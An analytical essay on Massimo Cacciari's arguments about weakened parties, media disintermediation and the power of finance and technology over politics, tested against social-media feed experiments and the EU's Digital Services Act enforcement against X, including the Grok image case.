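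Cacciari may have underestimated Vannacci's importance. Dagospia's *Cacciari vs gruber* (2026) objected that Vannacci already had 5 per cent support and that opponents are not beaten by censoring them. Dagospia is a gossip site and the figure is only a rough guide, but it is above the 3 per cent a party needed in 2022 to win seats from the proportional lists. Cacciari himself said that the left could celebrate if Vannacci ran alone, and that nothing would change if he returned to the right-wing coalition. If so, Vannacci's choice of allies might decide an election, which hardly makes him "the last of the problems".

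Cacciari had better reason to worry about publicity. Vannacci self-published his first book in 2023, and it became a bestseller after newspapers reported its comments about homosexuals. Television and the press can make an outsider famous by condemning him, and a host who wants to challenge a guest still has to put him on air. Cacciari's appeal to Gruber also gave Vannacci publicity, though less of it, because the quarrel produced another day of headlines about him.

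He has since applied his rule against censorship to a school textbook. In November 2026 the education minister, Giuseppe Valditara, proposed withdrawing the book, published by Laterza, because of its judgements on the government. Cacciari told Il Fatto Quotidiano that those judgements were rather summary, but that withdrawing the book would be a "liberticidal" piece of nonsense. He said that all censorship is wrong and only creates martyrs.

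### A critic of media politics on television

One November, in the few hours between the 5th and the 6th, thousands of people shared a text attributed to Cacciari that he had not written. The site Gli Stati Generali described the episode in "Il Cacciari che non c'era" ("The Cacciari who wasn't there"). In the opening lines, carried by Zazoom, the site attributes the text's success to a name, a pensive photograph and long, well-written prose. Nobody had to hack or imitate a newspaper. When *La Stampa* prints a column by Cacciari, an editor has dealt with him and is responsible for the page, but a text passed from phone to phone has no such guarantee, and readers who trust the friend who sent it have little reason to look for one.

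A false text can spread under Cacciari's name only because he is so well known, and his critics think he has courted this attention at the expense of his thinking. Barbano called him a "disorganic intellectual" in a August 2021 *HuffPost* article about the green pass, the certificate Italians needed to enter many public places during the pandemic. Barbano grants that Cacciari saw some real dangers before others did: prime ministerial decrees had weakened parliamentary control, some lockdown rules were unreasonable, and a moralism had grown up around them that reduced life to biology. But he thinks Cacciari confused democracies with regimes, and he blames a habit of exaggeration that suits talk shows.

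His more interesting claim is that exaggeration resembles disintermediation. A newcomer to the Five Star Movement, he writes, puts together pieces of history found on the internet and decides that Auschwitz and the prime minister's office are the same thing. A philosopher who takes an idea out of context to shock a television audience arrives at the same result in a different way. In both cases, the bodies that might have corrected them, such as a party, a faculty or an editorial board, are no longer involved. This argument applies Cacciari's own theory against him, because it treats mediation as something individual thinkers need as much as voters do.

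Later events count against Barbano's account of the political consequences. He argued that intellectuals of this kind can at most give shape to minority cultures that will never be able to govern, and he saw the same exaggeration in Meloni, who became prime minister fourteen months later. This suggests that exaggerating on television does not prevent someone with a party from building it up and winning power.

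The historian Raffaele Liucci wrote a pamphlet on Cacciari's "rise and decline", *Il politico della domenica* ("The Sunday Politician"). When *Libero* telephoned to ask about it, Cacciari said that he had never read the book or heard of Liucci, that he didn't care, and that he would sue if it accused him of stealing. Blitz Quotidiano reports that he then hung up. On *Otto e mezzo* in 2026, Gruber mentioned that the former Democratic leader Pier Luigi Bersani was travelling round Italy to talk to young people. Cacciari replied that neither he nor Bersani could fight the battle of ideas. Larocca reports that he said it needed a young political class. This partly answers Barbano, since Cacciari evidently does not think that a commentator can do a party's work. Still, it is odd that a man who complains about slogans calls a campaign an "absolute misery" and a politician "the last of the problems,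 not even the second to last".

### How much social media change opinion

Cacciari dates the decline of parties to the 1970s and 1980s, so his account does not depend on whether social media have transformed what people think about politics. That question does matter for anyone who wants to extend his argument to the platforms.

Mastropaolo, an emeritus professor of political science in Turin, told Cricenti and colleagues that old and new media alike do little to shift voters. People often take their political loyalties from their families, and when those loyalties change, the influence usually comes from school, work, neighbours and friends. He noted that the geography of the Italian right has stayed roughly the same since the early 1990s, although the parties that collect its votes have changed. Social media users mostly deal with people who agree with them, much as different talk shows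 have different viewers. In his reading, Donald Trump's tweets in 2016 mobilised people already inclined to vote Republican rather than winning over others, and they did so with the help of conventional media, which turned each tweet into an event.

Mastropaolo admitted that he was not a specialist in the field and that researchers knew little about how citizens use these media. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2023), the broadest survey of the evidence, partly contradicts him. It covered 496 articles and found that greater use of digital media was associated with more political participation and more exposure to news, especially in autocracies and new democracies. Greater use was also associated with lower political trust, more populism and more polarisation, especially in established democracies. Most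 of the articles were correlational, however. People who already distrust politicians may spend more time online looking for others who feel the same, which would link digital media use to distrust even if social media did not cause it.

Experiments can separate the two by randomly assigning what people see. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For ten days it moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others. Those who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.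 The change was small, but the intervention was brief and altered only the order of the posts.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a longer experiment in 2023 with nearly 5,000 American users. Each participant used either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on issues such as policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party allegiance and their feelings about the other side did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had discovered while it was on.

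These results support Mastropaolo's view of loyalties, at least over a few weeks, but suggest that he was too sceptical about opinions on particular issues. They also suggest that "disintermediation" is an inexact term. The algorithm in the second study showed users fewer posts from traditional news organisations and more from activists. It took over the news organisations' role as intermediary, selecting what users read without any requirement to justify the selection to them.

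Neither experiment can show what happens when a whole country uses such feeds for fifteen years and politicians, journalists and parties adapt to them. Participants who changed their feed still lived among people who had not changed theirs, and they watched the same television. Americans also have two dominant parties, whereas an Italian who tires of one right-wing party can switch to another, as many did between 2018 and 2022.

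Mastropaolo is closer to Cacciari on the language of politics. He traces its coarsening to commercial television and to Parliament, where a Lega deputy waved a noose in 1993 and a senator celebrated the fall of Romano Prodi's government in 2008 by eating mortadella. He thinks the presiding officers should have stopped such behaviour, and that it spread from Parliament to television and social media. He also agrees with Cacciari that voters have lost the help parties used to give them in understanding politics. He says the average voter knows little about it and has a living to earn, and that parties could help because they were also educational institutions.

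## Technical and financial power against political decision

Strong parties would achieve little if the governments they formed could not make important decisions, and Cacciari thinks that governments increasingly cannot. Since at least 2013 he has argued that power is shifting from elected politicians to financial markets and the people who direct technology. He attributes this partly to weak parties, but he also thinks that power itself has changed.

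### State and technique

Cacciari stated the idea most carefully in January 2019, in the conversation about Max Weber. In Italian and German philosophy, "Technique" (*la Tecnica*) means science, technology and administration taken together as one system with its own logic. It includes tax offices as well as laboratories, since both follow procedures that continue no matter who wins an election.

Cacciari told Bellusci that no modern state exists without scientific work, and that technique exists only within the state. A government needs statisticians to count the unemployed and engineers to run the power grid, while researchers need public money, universities and patent law. Yet he insisted that state and technique are "Two" and not "One". An engineer can tell a minister what a nuclear reactor would cost and how it might fail, but cannot decide whether the country should accept the risk.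 In his view, a good politician knows that scientific work is essential but still makes the decision.

This led him to reject two simpler positions, "politics in command" and "autonomous science", as equally utopian. The first phrase, which recalls a slogan of Mao's China, implies that a government can have whatever it orders. The second implies that science could choose its own aims and need nobody's permission or money. He added that capitalism unites politics and science in their very contradiction. He did not elaborate, but he may have meant that companies fund research for profit and states fund it for growth and power, so both push it forward although neither controls it.

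Bellusci then said that Weber thought industrialists were too busy running their firms to become professional politicians, and asked about tycoons who had done so, from Berlusconi to Trump. Cacciari answered that mixing politics with the economy produces "political capitalism", in which politics becomes a mere attribute of the economy, and that he believed this was the present phase. Weber had used a similar expression for something different, the profits people make through political power, for example by collecting taxes on a ruler's behalf. Cacciari's version does not require a billionaire in office, so it would presumably also cover a finance minister who writes a budget mainly to reassure bondholders.

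Cacciari's remedy was politicians who can oppose economic interests and have technical organisations of their own. Suppose a carmaker tells a minister that it will close a plant unless it gets a tax break. Good analysts can examine the company's accounts to find out whether the threat is real and help the minister make a counter-offer. Without them, the minister has to grant the tax break or risk the closure. Cacciari admitted that such politicians were so remote a prospect that the idea sounded like an abstract utopia. This seems inconsistent with his dismissal of two other ideas as utopian, but he presumably meant that those are impossible, while his own is only remote.

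### How much finance can dictate

Just over five years earlier he had been more hopeful. In *La Politica necessaria*, an interview with l'Unità from September 2013, he called for politics to recover its autonomy. He said that power had become porous and elusive, made up of a thousand variables and interests, and that this made politics more necessary. When the interviewer suggested that financial markets now set the rules and that breaking them would bring catastrophe, he replied that this constraint had always existed but had never been absolute, and that there were still cracks to exploit and alliances to make. For instance, a manufacturer may welcome the public spending that a bondholder fears, and a party that understands both can make use of their conflicting interests.

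Cacciari mocked people who saw only an exploited multitude facing invincible financial capital. He called this view a shopkeeper's gnosticism, after the ancient sects that divided the world between good and evil. He said the world had many centres of power and that a party should work like a multinational that knows where to invest.

By March 2025 he sounded much gloomier. Martinetti (2025) reported for *La Stampa* on his public dialogue in Turin with the philosopher Maurizio Ferraris, and a Brazilian institute republished the report in Portuguese. Cacciari said that democratic systems could not keep pace with the technological revolution and financial power, and that Trump was the culmination of this long trend. He saw American tariffs as both a defence against Chinese competition and a sign of weakness. He warned that if politicians kept denying their impotence, most citizens would decide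 that the solution was China or Putin.

"Keeping pace" covers two problems. A parliament may be too slow, because it takes three years to pass a law on a product that changes every few months. Or it may act quickly but lack power, because the company or the money can move abroad. Faster procedures would help with the first problem, but only a larger jurisdiction, or an agreement between several, would help with the second. Cacciari seems to have both in mind and does not separate them.

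Six days after the dialogue, Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, and share prices fell sharply. A week later, with investors also selling American government bonds, he suspended most of the increases for ninety days but kept a 10 per cent tariff on most imports. Investors had forced a retreat but had not got the policy they wanted. This is closer to Cacciari's 2013 description of a constraint that is never absolute than to his despair in 2025.

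### Governing technology without commanding it

At the end of the Turin dialogue, Cacciari said that politics must "govern and direct" technology, which could bring liberation or a tremendous dystopia. This sounds like the "politics in command" he had rejected in 2019.

The two statements are compatible if governing means something less than commanding. A health minister cannot order a vaccine to work by March, but can decide how much public money goes into developing it, who receives it first and what the manufacturer must disclose, provided somebody in the ministry can judge the manufacturer's claims. The minister sets aims and conditions for experts, who can say that something is impossible. Cacciari's 2019 remarks on vanity support this reading. He told Bellusci that vanity means believing one can do everything, whereas the will to power involves knowing what is needed to succeed and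 calculating which goals are within reach.

Even so, the Turin sentence is limited evidence. Martinetti thought both philosophers ended hopefully out of duty, after an evening of pessimism. Cacciari also said that we had hit bottom and could only go up, which is encouragement rather than an argument.

Ferraris instead emphasised that people should stop seeing artificial intelligence as an external threat. He said it is an extremely powerful human product, and that they should recognise this and use it. He also said that fear is a tool of government and that Elon Musk encourages this fear by distorting what AI does.

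Ferraris is right that talk of an alien force excuses the people who build and sell these systems. But a few companies, not "humanity", decided to release these models, and most of the people whose work the models change had no say. His advice therefore raises Cacciari's question about who can direct the technology again, but does not answer it.

In *Cacciari, con l’IA siamo alla vigilia di scelte radicali* (2026), a September interview with the Socialist Party's online daily Avanti, Cacciari described machines that set problems for themselves as well as solving them, and whose capacities exceed those of their makers. If so, Ferraris's point about human origins is only partly reassuring, because makers can lose control of what they make. Cacciari called AI practically irreversible and said it was rapidly reducing the labour needed in every sector. Unless this change was governed, he feared,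 society would divide into an "underground" of people in precarious work or on assistance and an "Olympus" of those who direct innovation financially and scientifically.

This looks very like the two-sided world he had mocked in 2013, but he presented it as a danger, with society still on the eve of "radical choices". A change can also be "irreversible" and leave room for choice. Nobody could uninvent the steam-powered mill, but parliaments limited the hours that children worked in it. He has yet to explain which choices he means, and who could make them if politics is as impotent as he says.

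One possible answer is for governments to act together. In Bergamo that November, according to Zazoom, he warned that enormous concentrations of financial and technological power were emerging beyond the control of "individual national governments", which leaves room for joint action. In Turin he had said that all true pro-Europeans wanted a political union. He blamed the failure to achieve it partly on the Union's indiscriminate enlargement, carried out by a political elite he considered weaker than that of the 1980s and 1990s and dependent on financial mechanisms.

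### Post-democracy

Cacciari's diagnosis resembles the one Colin Crouch gave in *Post-Democracy*, which came out in Italian in 2003. In Crouch's account, elections can still change governments, but rival teams of professional persuaders manage the debate and choose its few topics, while most citizens watch passively. Elected governments and elites who mostly represent business then settle policy in private.

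The term "post-democracy" is not central to Cacciari's vocabulary. It appears in the report of his Gallarate lecture, but not in the 2013 interview, the Weber conversation or Martinetti's report. Others in Italy have applied it more readily to technology. In 2018, Vita applied it to Davide Casaleggio's plans in *L'imbuto della post democrazia*, arguing that a country which replaces representation with votes on a privately owned platform falls into post-democracy. He also blamed the few large internet companies that manage the flow of knowledge.

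Crouch and Cacciari both connect the decline of democracy with the shrinking of the industrial working class and the hollowing out of its parties. But Crouch mainly blames large companies, which gain influence through lobbying, money and close contact with ministers, so stricter rules on those contacts should help. The problem Cacciari describes would remain even without lobbying, because an honest government might still be unable to understand the technology or reach the people who control it. Crouch's theory suggests that laws on technology companies will be weak, while Cacciari's suggests that even a strong law will be hard to enforce.

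### The European Union against X

The European Union's dispute with X, Musk's social network, is a test of these expectations, though not one that Cacciari proposed. The Digital Services Act, which the European Parliament and the member governments adopted in October 2022, is a strong law, at least on paper. It makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission supervises them and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

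On 5 December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches. X sold the blue checkmark in a way that deceived users and exposed them to impersonation and other scams. Its register of advertisements was opaque and unreliable. It also failed to give researchers proper access to public data, which, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), undermined research into several risks to society. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the fine in *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025) as proof that the DSA "can bite".

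X challenged the fine in court and also began to comply. On 16 February 2026 Musk, X and xAI Holdings each appealed to the EU's General Court, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) lists the holding company's eight arguments. The company denies that it is the provider of X, disputes that Musk and his companies form a single economic entity, and complains that the fine covers a period before it existed. Several of these arguments concern who is answerable for the platform, which a regulator must establish before it can control anything. In March, X sent the Commission a plan to change the checkmark, as Agence Europe's *X undertakes to make “changes” to its auditing system* reported.

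The Commission accepted a second plan from X in July. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will make its advertising register easier to search, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop contractually barring them from collecting it automatically. The board of national regulators had judged the plan as a whole insufficient, largely because of its audit arrangements, but the Commission clarified several points and accepted it. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the changes and must then submit an independent audit.

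A public authority has obtained commitments from one of the world's richest men that he had not offered before the fine, which counts against the claim that politics is simply powerless. But the deadline for a searchable register of advertisements falls more than three years after the investigation opened, and the changes concern transparency, not what X's algorithm promotes. They will help researchers see what the platform does to public debate, which is necessary for governing the platform but not sufficient.

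A harder case, still open, began in late 2025 and early 2026, when users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. The Act relies on platforms to report their own risks, but none of X's three annual reports had mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that self-assessment cannot work if a platform decides which of its services to assess, and that Europe should enforce its existing rules vigorously before adding new ones. Her criticism comes close to Cacciari's remedy of 2019. A regulator that depends mainly on a company for information about its technology is poorly placed to contradict it.

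Some of the strongest resistance to the Commission, however, comes from another government. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's appeal and accused the Commission of overreach. A Commission spokesman replied that making such laws was the EU's "sovereign right" and that the case would not affect tariff talks with Washington. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) is marked "sensitive" and carries instructions to shred copies, yet it is available on the website of a US House of Representatives committee.

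One could call this political capitalism, with a government acting as a billionaire's lawyer, but it seems at least as likely that the administration is defending American companies because it regards them as a source of national strength. Musk does not always get his way in Washington. In 2025 he called Trump's tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination", and Trump signed it into law anyway. Cacciari's remark that technique never exists outside the state explains this better than his later warnings do. Washington may still be able to control the power that Rome cannot, and what looks from Italy like technology escaping politics is partly American politics prevailing over Italian politics.

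American pressure has not stopped enforcement so far. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had breached the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still reply before any final decision.

The EU is large enough to confront a company like X. Even if the Commission wins in court, Cacciari would still have grounds to complain that voters have only indirect control over how hard it presses such companies. An Italian who thinks it let X off too lightly in July cannot vote out the officials responsible. She can vote for a member of the European Parliament, which approves the Commission as a whole every five years, and for a national government, which nominates one commissioner.
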